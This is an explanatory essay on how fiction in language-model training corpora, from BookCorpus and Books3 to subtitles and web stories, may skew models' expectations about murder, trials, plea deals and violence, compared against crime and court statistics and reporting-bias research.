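# How fiction in training data shapes what language models expect of crime, courts, negotiation and violence

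## Fiction in training data and what counts as a model's belief

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Developers train it on trillions of words of existing text. Some of that text is fiction: novels, scripts, film and television subtitles, fan fiction and other writing about openly invented events. Murders, trials and armed showdowns are far more common in fiction than in ordinary life. A model trained on fiction might overestimate how often they happen, which could affect its answers about legal trouble, bargaining or violence.

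According to court statistics, very few criminal cases end in a trial, since most defendants plead guilty. Someone who knew the courts only from crime novels would probably guess that most do, because novels that follow a case past the arrest tend to finish in a courtroom. The actual share of cases that end in a trial is a base rate, meaning how often something happens in the world. The novel reader's guess is a prior, the probability a person or model gives to an outcome before learning anything specific about the case. Researchers call the gap between how often people write about something and how often it happens reporting bias.

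Cicero wrote a tenth of all surviving Latin, and his works contain 70 percent of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic", according to Schneier on Security's *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*. Anyone who judged Roman opinion by counting words would mostly be measuring Cicero's opinion. The essay raises a similar concern about the scripted speech in training data, since police dramas make up a quarter of prime-time television, but it reports no test of whether models expect more murder as a result.

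### How a model learns from text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text that the developer has assembled (the pretraining corpus). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, illustrate the idea with the opening of *Moby-Dick*. Older systems estimated these probabilities by counting how often "me" follows "Call" and how often "Ishmael" follows "me". A neural network approximates them without keeping explicit counts, and it can use far more of the preceding text.

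This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. It uses the same rule to adjust the model whether a line comes from a legal thriller or a court's annual report.

Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant with a consistent manner and values. Developers can later resume next-word training on chosen texts. This is called continued pretraining, and it is a convenient way to add fiction to an existing model. For example, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a set of 150 books for this purpose, balanced across genres.

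### Three ways to elicit a belief

A model's "belief" here means a stable pattern in its estimates, completions and decisions, whether or not it has inner experience. Researchers can look for this pattern by asking the model for an estimate ("What percentage of felony cases go to trial?"), having it finish an incomplete sentence, or giving it a decision to make, such as how to advise a defendant on a plea offer.

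The answers need not agree. Suppose a model gives an accurate, low figure when a researcher asks for the percentage, because government reports in its corpus contain that figure. Given the opening "Six months after his arrest for burglary, Daniel", the same model continues with a jury filing into court. Asked to advise the defendant, it recommends the plea. It would not be odd for a model to state a base rate, continue a story and give cautious advice in these ways, and it would be hard to say which response shows what it "really" expects.

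In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) studied which social associations models pick up from novels. They avoided direct questions, such as whether men or women are better suited to childcare, because a model might recognise the question as a test for bias. Instead, they gave models unfinished passages to complete. In one, a narrator has been hunting a murderer for three days and the text breaks off at "Finally, I caught". The researchers collected 50 completions of each prompt and had GPT-4 sort them by the kind of person who appeared.

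One weakness of open sentences is that the prompt can suggest a genre. The murderer prompt already sounds like a detective novel, so a completion full of detective-novel conventions may show only that the model has identified the genre correctly. Completions reflect both the model's expectations about the world and its source weight, the probability it implicitly gives to the preceding text being of a certain kind, such as a novel or a court record. Stated estimates avoid some of this mixing, but they are more exposed to post-training and to memorised statistics. Decisions come closest to how people use models, but a recommendation to accept a plea could come from a high estimate of the risk of conviction or from a general tendency towards caution. A finding from one method therefore can't simply replace findings from the others.

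### The early book and subtitle collections

OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018 on BookCorpus, a collection of novels. Google combined BookCorpus with Wikipedia to train BERT, a model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Going by the proportions Roland and So give, about a quarter of BERT's training text was fiction. BookCorpus appealed to engineers partly because it contained full texts with their sentences in the right order. Engineers also commonly believed that the language of fiction was rich enough to cover all sorts of social situations, a belief that Roland and So describe as mostly unexamined.

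BookCorpus was a narrow selection. Its makers took free books of at least 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site for self-published authors. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, obtained the original files and found 7,185 unique books among the advertised 11,038. Romance accounted for 26.1 percent of the files and fantasy for 13.6 percent, and a separate vampire category held 600 books. This matters for any claim about crime or courts, because a model trained on BookCorpus was trained on a lot of romance and probably on less courtroom procedure than a collection of legal thrillers of the same size would contain.

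Project Gutenberg offers about 70,000 books, most with expired copyrights, so its crime stories are mostly old. Books3 was newer and much larger. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, made it from a pirate library, and Meta used both it and Gutenberg to train the first Llama model. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) gives their combined size as 177 gigabytes. Madhusudan and colleagues checked their list of bestselling novels against both collections and found 59 to 92 percent of each decade's titles in Books3 and 3 to 8 percent in Gutenberg.

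The best-known estimate of how much of Books3 is fiction comes from the journalist Alex Reisner (2023). In *Revealed*, he extracted the book numbers from roughly 190,000 entries, matched more than 170,000 of them to a catalogue, and counted about one-third as fiction. This is a share of titles, and the share of words could be higher or lower, depending on how long the novels are. Reisner also found no labels for title, author or genre in the data. The sample entry he printed opens with the publisher's notice that the book is a work of fiction, but such a notice appears only once, before many thousands of words of story. Later users of books often remove even this notice. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* removed front matter from its 150-book set and divided the stories into passages of 500 to 800 tokens.

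Film and television entered training data through OpenSubtitles, which became part of the Pile, a popular training collection released in 2020. The A.V. Club's *AI is training itself on Hollywood's subtitles more than its scripts* reports that the dataset covers about 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes, including every Best Picture nominee from 1950 to 2016. Some of this material is nonfiction. Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025) identified hundreds of documentaries and more than a thousand episodes of news programmes and documentary series, including 111 episodes of the BBC's *Panorama*. The same article reports that Apple, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Bloomberg and Anthropic used the subtitles.

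### Newer corpora, and text about fiction

Most training text now comes from the open web, and separate book collections are now less prominent in the corpora that developers publish. For example, the Allen Institute for AI released the training recipe for its open model Olmo 3. Web pages supply 76.1 percent of the model's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens, and academic PDFs supply 13.6 percent, according to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). The rest is code, mathematics and a small amount of text from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, with no separate category for books.

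Web text still includes some fiction, because people post stories online. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *Organize the Web*. They took 200 billion tokens of cleaned text from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open corpora, and trained small classifiers to sort each page by topic and format. Creative writing made up 1.9 percent of the tokens.

The figure is only a rough measure of stories. The category includes poems and song lyrics, which inflate the figure, but leaves out film transcripts, which are grouped with interviews and transcripts of court hearings. The classifier also makes mistakes. On pages where the larger model that supplied the labels was confident, the classifier chose the same format 91.8 percent of the time, and 80.5 percent in its worst category. Because creative writing is so rare, errors of that size could shift its total noticeably.

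Training data also includes plot summaries, reviews and fan wikis, which describe invented events, and there may be more of this text than of fiction itself. A summary of a courtroom drama reports in a matter-of-fact present tense that the jury acquits, and a fan wiki may list a fictional detective's cases like an encyclopedia. Some of this writing names the film or book it describes, which gives a model a clue that the events are invented, but a sentence from the middle of a summary gives much less of a clue. Removing novels from a corpus leaves all of this text in place. Roland and So compared a BERT model trained with novels against one trained without them, and both were still trained on Wikipedia, including its plot summaries.

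Wettig and colleagues have no category for text about fiction, but several of their categories include some. The topic Entertainment, which covers film and television along with music and celebrities, accounts for 8.1 percent of tokens. The topic Literature, which includes criticism but also linguistics and philosophy, accounts for 4.9 percent. User reviews of every sort, which are classed as a format, make up 1.9 percent. Each percentage is an upper limit on the text about fiction in that category. The figure for reviews can't be added to the other two, because topic and format are separate ways of sorting the same pages.

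Their instructions for sorting by topic place a story under whatever it is about, so a short story about a burglary belongs to Crime & Law and not to Literature. The 3.1 percent of tokens in Crime & Law therefore includes legal news, commentary and an unstated amount of crime fiction. Fiction's share of the text about trials probably affects a model's beliefs about trials more than its share of all the training text does. Wettig and colleagues released their annotated corpus, so someone could estimate how much of the text about trials is fiction.

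### Filters, duplicates and repeated passes

The amount of fiction on the web is only a starting point, because developers select from it. A quality filter scores each page and keeps the high scorers, and the meaning of "quality" varies a good deal. FineWeb-Edu's filter rates educational value. The DCLM filter favours pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Developers can also set the proportions of topics and formats directly, choosing the mix that should score best on benchmark tests. Wettig and colleagues compared the results, here as percentages of tokens:

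| Category | Cleaned web text | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter | Mix tuned to two benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Creative writing (format) | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| User reviews (format) | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Entertainment (topic) | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Literature (topic) | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Crime & Law (topic) | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

The share of creative writing differs eighteenfold between the last two columns, although every column starts from the same web text. The methods were meant to find useful text, and they changed the share of fiction as a side effect.

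Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, changes the balance again. Olmo 3's developers used it to cut their web pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. A famous short story that hundreds of sites have copied then counts about as much as an obscure one. In BookCorpus, which skipped this step, Bandy and Vincent found 2,930 books in more than one copy, including six in five copies, often because the same book sat in several genre folders. A romance that was also a vampire story could count twice as much as a plain romance.

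Repeating fiction during training raises its share. If fiction is a fraction *f* of the distinct text, and training passes over it *r* times for every pass over the rest, its effective share is *rf* / (*rf* + 1 − *f*). Four passes over the 1.9 percent that is creative writing would raise its share to about 7 percent. *Olmo 3* describes deliberately repeating higher-quality text, up to a limit of roughly four to seven passes over any one part of the corpus. The Olmo 3 team divided web pages by topic and quality but not by format, so it set no target for fiction.

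Applying the lowest and highest creative-writing shares in the table to Olmo 3's 4.51 trillion web tokens still gives a rough estimate of between 14 and 244 billion tokens of creative writing. BookCorpus, which the first GPT was trained on, contained just under one billion words. Even the low estimate is roughly ten times that amount, although it would be only about 0.2 percent of Olmo 3's corpus. Fiction has shrunk as a share of training text while growing in volume, and it isn't obvious which change matters more for a model's expectations.

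### What the laboratories do not disclose

Little of this arithmetic can be done for the leading commercial models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the share of fiction in the corpora behind their current systems. Information was already limited for GPT-3. Its 2020 paper named two book collections, Books1 and Books2. Reisner reports that people suspect Books1 is Project Gutenberg and that no one outside OpenAI knows what is in Books2.

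Lawsuits have revealed some of the sources of training data. Meta employees downloaded tens of gigabytes of books from LibGen, a pirate library of roughly eight million titles, to help train Llama 3, Quartz reports. OpenAI has acknowledged using LibGen data but says it last did so in 2021, according to *The Unbelievable Scale of AI's Pirated Books Problem* (2025). The settlement described in Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy its copies of LibGen and a second pirated collection, PiLiMi, once the litigation is over. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) repeats a report that Meta considered buying the publisher Simon & Schuster for its training data.

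These records show that companies obtained books in bulk, but they provide much less information about fiction. LibGen also holds research papers, and a list of titles in a pirate library doesn't show which ones a company selected, how many times it trained on them, or how much other text was in the training data. If a commercial model overestimates how often cases go to trial, outsiders can't search its training data for the reason.

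## How crime, trials and bargaining in stories differ from the record

Outsiders who can't search a model's training data can still study its mistakes. If stories have shaped the model's expectations, its mistakes should differ from official records in the same ways that stories do. Newspapers also differ from those records, so the most informative mistakes are ones that fiction would produce and news would not.

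### Official figures for crime and courts

The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimates that US police forces recorded about 1.12 million violent crimes and 5.25 million property crimes in 2025. Violent crimes made up 17.6 percent of the total. Violent crime here means murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, and property crime means burglary, theft and car theft. Neither category includes fraud, drug offences or minor assaults, so the percentage would change if they were counted.

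In 2025, murders made up about one in 80 violent crimes and one in 450 of all crimes in the two categories. The murder rate was 4.1 per 100,000 people, tied with 1955 and 1956 for the lowest since the FBI's estimates began in 1936. The rate was 6.6 in 2022, so a model that gives a figure near that may simply be repeating an older report.

Police "clear" a crime when they arrest someone for it or close the case by exceptional means, for instance because the suspect has died. In 2025 they cleared 47.4 percent of violent crimes and 17.4 percent of property crimes. The FBI summary has no separate figure for murder, but in *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher used the bureau's monthly data to put the murder clearance rate at 66.5 percent, up from around 50 percent in 2021 and 2022. He attributes the rise partly to police solving a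 roughly steady number of murders while the total fell. Asher's *Summarizing a Historic 2025 Crime Report with Charts & Tables* (2026) reports that the final data also showed the highest rate in decades.

Germany solves more than 90 percent of its homicides, while the United States solved nearly 58 percent in 2023, according to NewsNation's *Nearly half of all US murders go unsolved, data shows*.

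Of the people sentenced in US federal courts in fiscal year 2025, 97.7 percent had pleaded guilty and 2.3 percent had gone to trial, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*. The Commission counted trials in 102 of 405 murder cases, about a quarter, but in only 75 of 25,119 immigration cases. Novelists who write about murder are therefore writing about an offence that goes to trial about eleven times as often as the average. A model that predicts trials in a quarter of federal murder cases would be accurate, but it would be wrong to apply that figure to crime in general.

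The Commission's figures leave out anyone who was acquitted or whose case was dismissed. Pew Research Center (2019) used court data on all 79,704 federal defendants in fiscal year 2018 and found that 90 percent pleaded guilty, 8 percent had their cases dismissed and 2 percent went to trial. Only 320 people were acquitted. Pew's count for fiscal year 2022, which appears in Crime and Justice News' *Trump Seeks Trial Acquittal*, was similar, with 290 acquittals and 1,379 convictions at trial among 71,954 defendants. Those acquittals amount to 0.4 percent of everyone charged and 17 percent of those who went to trial, so asking a model how often defendants win is ambiguous unless the question specifies which group is meant.

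State courts handle most American prosecutions, and their figures are less precise. Nolo's *How Many Criminal Cases Actually Go to Trial?* cites estimates of about 95 percent guilty pleas in state cases. Many of these pleas result from bargaining. Prosecutors don't have the resources to try every case and sometimes want to avoid risking an acquittal. Defendants usually get a lighter sentence or lesser charges and save the cost of a trial. The plea deal is probably the most common serious negotiation in criminal justice, and it mostly happens outside the courtroom.

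### Counts of violence in fiction

Researchers use content analysis to measure fiction in a comparable way. They set rules for what counts as a violent act, a death or a verb for killing, then apply them to a sample of episodes or films.

*Death rates of characters in soap operas on British television* (Crayford, Hooper and Evans, 1997) tracked deaths in four soap operas from 1985 to mid-1997. Only *Coronation Street* and *EastEnders* had enough information about their characters to estimate how many deaths would be expected among real people of the same ages over the same years. *Coronation Street* had about three and a half times the expected number. *EastEnders* had nearly eight times, a higher ratio than Formula One drivers had. But *EastEnders* had only 17 deaths, so its ratio is uncertain and could range from about four to eleven.

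In the four soaps together, 64 percent of deaths had an external cause, such as murder, suicide, a car accident or a plane crash, compared with 3.2 percent of deaths in the United Kingdom. Most of this twentyfold gap comes from age, because soap characters tend to die young, and the few real people who die young often die from external causes. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, external causes were still 2.7 times as common in the soaps as expected.

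Fiction can misrepresent how people die even when its overall death rate is close to the real one. Rob Stepney examined deaths in *The Archers*, a long-running BBC radio serial about a village. He found that the characters' risk of traumatic death was far above the national average but their overall death rate was slightly below it, according to Medical Xpress' *It could be dangerous living in Ambridge* (2011).

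Amir Tohidi of CSSLab, a social science group at the University of Pennsylvania, and three colleagues carried out a much larger count, using film dialogue. According to CSSLab, they searched the dialogue of 166,534 films released between 1970 and 2020 for verbs such as "kill" and "murder". They counted only active statements, leaving out questions, negations and passive sentences, as well as shootings and stabbings described in other words. They found such statements in 6.97 percent of the films, and the use of such language rose over the period in both crime films and other genres. The count misses violence that is shown but not mentioned. This matters less for research on language models, because a model trained on subtitles gets the words without the pictures.

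*The association between the rise of gun violence in popular US primetime television dramas* examined segments of these dramas from 2000 to 2018. The share of segments with violence rose from 22.4 percent in 2000 to 41.4 percent in 2011, then fell to 27.1 percent in 2018. The share of violent segments that featured guns rose from 21.1 percent at the start of the period to 33.3 percent at the end.

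Characters in some genres also resolve most of their conflicts by force. For *Violence Depicted in Superhero-Based Films Stratified by Protagonist/Antagonist and Gender* (2020), Muller, Moroco and colleagues had five reviewers count violent acts in ten superhero films from 2015 and 2016. Heroes averaged 22.7 acts an hour and villains 17.5. Superhero films are not typical of fiction, and a count of violent acts doesn't show how often fictional quarrels end in agreement. Still, a model trained on their scripts would learn from stories in which sympathetic characters use force more often than their enemies do.

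The table puts the official figures beside the closest measurements of fiction. "Not counted" means that none of these content analyses measured the item.

| Item | Official record | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 17.6% of US violent and property crimes, 2025 | 27.1% of segments in US prime-time dramas, 2018 |
| Murder | 0.2% of US violent and property crimes, 2025 | Killing verbs in the dialogue of 6.97% of films, 1970–2020 |
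| External causes of death, including homicide | 3.2% of UK deaths | 64% of deaths in four British soaps, 1985–1997 |
| Murders solved | 66.5% in the US, 2025 | Not counted |
| Cases that go to trial | 2.3% of US federal defendants, 2022 | Not counted |
| Acquittals | 0.4% of US federal defendants, 2022 | Not counted |
| Guns in violent incidents | 6% of US assaults, 30% of robberies and about 72% of murders, 2025 | 33.3% of violent segments in US prime-time dramas, 2018 |
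| Police use of guns | No figure in the FBI summary | Not counted |
| How disputes end | 97.7% of US federal sentences follow a guilty plea, 2025 | Heroes commit 22.7 violent acts an hour in ten superhero films |

Few of these rows measure the same thing in fiction and in the record. Some of the fiction figures count segments of dramas rather than crimes, or films in which someone talks about killing rather than murders. The soap operas offer the best match because the researchers compared deaths with deaths and adjusted for age. On police guns, the FBI summary covers only attacks on officers. Of the 90,178 officers assaulted in 2025, 3.7 percent faced a firearm.

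The gaps matter most for the courts. It seems plausible that most fictional cases reach a jury, but none of these studies tested this.

### Violent death in the news

Newspapers also cover violent death out of proportion to how often it happens. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (Casolino, 2020) describes an earlier study that compared mortality statistics with six months of coverage in two American newspapers from 1975, measured by the number of reports, the number of deaths in them and the space they took up. The newspapers gave too little coverage to every form of disease and too much to violent and catastrophic deaths. Studies of television and radio news found an even stronger bias of the same kind.

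Casolino searched the archives of the *New York Times* and three Italian newspapers, about 42 million entries. The word "killed" appears in about 3 percent of the *New York Times* entries, but that figure includes wars and accidents, so it doesn't measure how much murder the paper covers. Casolino also estimates that censorship kept about 75 percent of domestic deaths and suicides out of print in periods such as Italy's Fascist era. A corpus of old newspapers might therefore understate violence in some places and years.

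A model that overestimates how common murder is could have learned this from novels, the news or both. An overestimate of trials is probably also hard to trace to one source. Reporters cover dramatic trials at length and seldom write about routine plea hearings, so a model trained only on newspapers could also expect too many trials. Police shootings appear in both news and police drama, so either could explain why a model overestimates them.

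### Errors that would point to fiction

News and fiction differ most in how cases end. Reporters write about a murder before anyone knows who committed it, and their coverage eventually stops if the police never find out, whereas a mystery writer knows the killer from the start and readers expect to learn the name. *The Cultivation of Idealistic Moral Expectations* (Bilandzic, Schnell and Sukalla, 2019) describes the traditional plot of crime drama as one in which a crime upsets the social order, and order returns once investigators have identified the culprit and the culprit has been punished. Even a vigilante series such as *Dexter* follows this pattern, because its hero punishes people the courts let go.

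A model that relied on this plot would predict that police solve nearly every murder, which is close to the truth in Germany but clearly wrong in the United States. Asking about both countries would help, because a well-informed model should give a much lower figure for the United States, while one that relied on detective stories might give a high figure for both. The question should also specify a year, since the share of murders solved in the United States rose from about 50 percent to 66.5 percent between 2022 and 2025.

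Courtroom confessions look like an even better test of fiction's influence. In a familiar scene from legal drama, a witness breaks down under cross-examination and admits to the crime. Real defendants admit guilt in court every day, but they do it by entering a plea, often after their lawyers have negotiated the terms. Confessions from the witness stand are probably rare in news reports. If a model often added one when continuing a dry account of a hearing, with nothing in the prompt to suggest a thriller, fiction would be the likely source.

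Detective writers also like ingenious killers with rare poisons and carefully built alibis, but most real murders are simpler. About 72 percent of American murders in 2025 involved a firearm, according to Asher. In the FBI's more detailed incident data, 35 percent of homicide victims knew the offender without being related to them, and 18 percent were killed by a stranger. News differs less from fiction here, because reporters also favor bizarre murders. But local news still covers many ordinary shootings, so a model that predicts poison as a likely weapon in an American murder probably learned to do so from stories.

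A model that expects wrongdoers to be caught may not have learned this from fiction. Bilandzic and colleagues gave 291 Germans a description of a world in which people usually get what they deserve, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how typical it was of different kinds of television. Crime drama scored 4.43 and television in general 4.10. The difference is small, and both scores are close to the middle of the scale. The researchers also cite two studies of Dutch prime-time television that found themes of law, order and fairness in factual programmes as well as fiction.

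Of these candidates, the witness-stand confession and a high solution rate for every country seem the most useful, because it is hard to see how news would produce either. But the claim that both are typical of fiction still rests on common knowledge of the genres. Counting confessions and solved cases in a large sample of crime fiction would give stronger evidence.

### Television and viewers' beliefs

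George Gerbner, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, began the best-known research on whether stories change what people expect of the world in the 1960s. He proposed that people who watch a lot of television come to see the real world as similar to the one on screen, an idea called cultivation theory (Miller, 2024, *Cultivation theory*). Researchers test this by using content analysis to describe the world on television, then surveying viewers to see whether heavy viewers' answers are closer to that description. They ask about facts, such as how much violence there is, and about attitudes, such as the "mean world" belief that you can't be too careful in dealing with people.

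On average, people who watch more television are only slightly more likely to hold beliefs that match what it shows. Pooled results from 406 independent samples, going back to the 1970s, give a correlation of about 0.11, which corresponds to roughly 1 percent of the variation in those beliefs between people. The correlation has stayed fairly stable over the decades, despite great changes in television.

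Critics question whether even this correlation shows that television changes beliefs. People in dangerous neighbourhoods may stay at home in the evening and watch more television, so their fear of crime could come from the neighbourhood. Poverty, illness and age could create similar links, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. The measure of viewing is also weak. Potter (1994), in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, a critique of the field's methods, states the theory's central prediction in terms of how much television people say they watch, and people can easily misjudge that.

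The kind of television people watch may also matter. Abdallah and Jöckel cite one study that found the mean-world effect particularly strong among viewers of non-fiction crime shows, and another that linked it to local news. Some of the fear that researchers attribute to television in general may therefore come from factual programmes.

In *Fictional narratives cultivate just-world beliefs* (2008), Markus Appel found that people who watched more fiction on television believed more strongly in a just world, in which people get what they deserve. People who watched more television overall tended to believe in a mean world. In a 2008 research bulletin, OnFiction suggested this may be because news makes viewers feel for the victims of cruel events, while fiction offers models of what to do about injustice. On this account, heavy exposure to stories might lead someone to overestimate both how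 common crime is and how reliably criminals are punished.

Later evidence for the link is mixed. Bilandzic and colleagues used Appel's questions in a survey of 520 German adults and adjusted for age, gender, education and total viewing. They found no detectable association between how often people watched crime drama and how strongly they believed in a just world. Each extra hour of total daily viewing was associated with a rise in that belief of about 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance. This fits poorly with Appel's finding that people who watch more television overall have a darker outlook.

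The clearest predictor in the German survey was how easily people became absorbed in stories. People who were easily absorbed also gave more favourable answers about doctors' altruism and society's tolerance of eccentric people. Stories may have made these people more optimistic, or these people may just be more inclined to agree with survey statements.

Experiments avoid the problem that people choose what to watch. Appel and Richter (2007) gave 81 people either a story that contained true and false claims about the real world or a control story. The false claims had a large effect on what readers believed, and the effect was even larger in a group tested two weeks later. Readers were less certain of their beliefs immediately after reading, but their certainty was back to its usual level after two weeks. This is good evidence that people absorb false claims from fiction. It is weaker evidence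 that they absorb false base rates, because a detective novel rarely states that police solve 95 percent of murders, and a reader would have to infer that figure from many novels in which the murder is solved.

### From viewers to models

Two differences between viewers and models suggest that fiction would affect models more. According to Miller, cultivation theorists expect television to influence viewers most on subjects they have little experience of. A language model has no direct experience of court hearings or quiet neighbourhoods, so everything it has learned about them came from its training data. Viewers also usually know when they are watching a drama, but a model may be trained on a passage from the middle of a novel with no title or label to mark it as fiction.

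Other differences suggest the opposite. The Germans in the 2019 survey watched an average of 184 minutes of television a day, roughly a fifth of their waking hours, although not all of it was fiction. Creative writing made up only 1.9 percent of the cleaned web text that Wettig and colleagues classified. Models also train on crime statistics, legal guides and court documents that few television viewers ever read.

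The human studies are therefore more useful for suggesting which beliefs to test than for predicting the size of the effect. Researchers cannot control how much television people watch over a lifetime, but developers choose a model's training data, so they can train two copies that differ only in the amount of fiction and compare their answers.

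## How next-word training turns stories into expectations

Next-word training teaches a model how often things appear in text. People don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen, so these frequencies are an unreliable guide to base rates. Researchers measured this mismatch several years before large language models existed, because it was spoiling their attempts to collect everyday knowledge from web pages automatically.

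### Reporting bias

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses word counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appears about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 0.7 million times. "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time". The text also distorts how often accidents happen. According to official figures for the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and aeroplanes about once every 80 million miles, but the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

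This is partly because writers leave out what readers can take for granted, so hardly anyone reports that a person breathed. Writers also prefer subjects that interest people, such as murder, however rare they are.

Gordon and Van Durme hypothesized that the bias varies by genre and expected considerable differences between an encyclopedia and fiction, but they did not count words separately by genre. Their web text mixed news, history, discussion and stories in unknown proportions. The count of 2.8 million murders therefore shows that text as a whole exaggerates murder, but not how much of the exaggeration comes from stories.

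Text also contains indirect evidence about ordinary life. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. Crime fiction can contain the same kind of evidence. If a lawyer in a novel tells a client that only a fool turns down a plea offer, the scene implies that most defendants accept one, even if this client's trial then fills 200 pages. A neural network that uses long stretches of context could in principle pick up this implication, which a program that counts the word "trial" would miss.

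### Human actions in older models

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested whether neural networks do better than counting. They had BERT, RoBERTa (a later model of the same kind) and GPT-2 complete sentences such as "The person is ..." and recorded the scores the models gave to about 20 actions and life events. They compared these scores with how often each event happens in an American lifetime, using published estimates such as 23,040 breaths a day and one murder in every 229 deaths.

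Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the overall distance from reality. It is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. Raw word counts were closest to reality at 2.94, followed by RoBERTa at 3.08 and BERT and GPT-2 at 3.77 each.

The scores for individual events are more mixed. Here they are as percentages of each source's total:

| Event | Real frequency | Web word counts | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
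|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breathing | 24.2 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Dying | under 0.000001 | 15.5 | 3.7 | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Being arrested | under 0.000001 | 5.1 | 0.52 | 9.9 | 0.25 |
| Being murdered | under 0.000001 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 0.13 |

BERT and RoBERTa exaggerated murder more than the word counts did, while GPT-2 exaggerated it less. Thinking, breathing and blinking make up almost 90 percent of the real total, so the overall distances probably depend more on how the models scored those three than on how they scored murder. The murder row also includes the word "killed", which also covers deaths in wars and accidents. Shwartz and Choi point out that a model's score for a word isn't a frequency, although people often use it as a proxy for plausibility.

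Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT overestimated dying because Wikipedia has many entries about dead historical figures. The table gives this little support, since BERT's score for dying is well below both the web count and RoBERTa's score. Shwartz and Choi attribute RoBERTa's high scores for murder and arrest to newsworthy events on the web. They don't mention novels in either explanation, although about a quarter of BERT's training text was fiction. The experiment can't show whether fiction contributed, because no two models in it differed only in the fiction they were trained on.

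They also asked models what happens next after everyday events. After "The man received a parking ticket", the first GPT model continued that he had to pay the ticket, while two versions of GPT-2 continued that he was arrested. The method searched for high-probability text, so these continuations did not come from random sampling. OpenAI trained the first GPT on self-published novels and GPT-2 on web pages, so the model trained on novels gave the less dramatic and more accurate answer. This is only one example, but it is a reason not to assume that every dramatic prediction comes from fiction.

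### The effect of scale

The largest of these models had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Later models are hundreds of times larger, and the best evidence on whether size corrects reporting bias comes from work on the colours of everyday objects.

People seldom write "yellow banana", because bananas are normally yellow. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found "green banana" 332 percent more often than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. They asked people how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours, then asked language models the same question. The models' answers matched the misleading counts in text more closely than they matched people's answers.

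Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test on much larger models and reached the opposite conclusion. For objects with one typical colour, picking the colour that occurs most often beside the object's name in text gives the right answer 43.9 percent of the time. With five solved examples in the prompt, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 19.7 percent and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, scored 82.3 percent. Google's PaLM scored 53.0 percent at 8 billion parameters and 80.8 percent at 540 billion. As PaLM grew, its answers also moved closer to human judgments and slightly further from the colour frequencies in text.

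The two studies disagree mainly because they tested models of different sizes, but the prompt mattered almost as much. The largest PaLM model scored only 53.0 percent without the five examples. Liu and colleagues also asked models what colour "most" objects of a kind have. They suggest that large models may have learned that writers don't use words like "most" with unusual colours. If so, the wording of the question steers the model towards text that describes what is typical.

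Smaller modern models still show the colour bias. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) examined Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in a task where the model puts one of its own internal representations into words. It reported that an increase of one standard deviation in the imbalance between colours in the training text multiplied the odds of a biased answer by 5.7 to 9.3. But the imbalance predicted individual biased answers only a little better than chance.

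Other kinds of reporting bias may be harder to fix with scale. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from images and captions. Caption writers rarely count objects or say what happened before a picture was taken, and the models were poor at both. More data and parameters did not fix this, but captions written to include the missing information did. They set colours aside as an easy case, because "black" means much the same for shoes and for horses, while "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. Their work concerns skills that captions fail to teach, so it is only an analogy for exaggerated rates of murder or trial.

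Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, found that models almost always gave a higher probability to "The teacher bought the laptop" than to "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent in preferring "The nanny tutored the boy" to the reverse, which is possible but less likely. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reported that models did not reliably distinguish even possible from impossible events when the possible event was unusual and the relatedness of the words gave no clue. A case can end in either a plea or a trial, so judging which is more common is the kind of judgment these models made less consistently.

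Recent models also get proportions wrong when they invent people. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that managers hold 3.5 percent of jobs worldwide but 13.5 percent of the jobs that Llama 4 gave to invented characters, the highest share among the models tested. The paper calls this reporting bias, but post-training that favours pleasant, successful characters could produce the same pattern.

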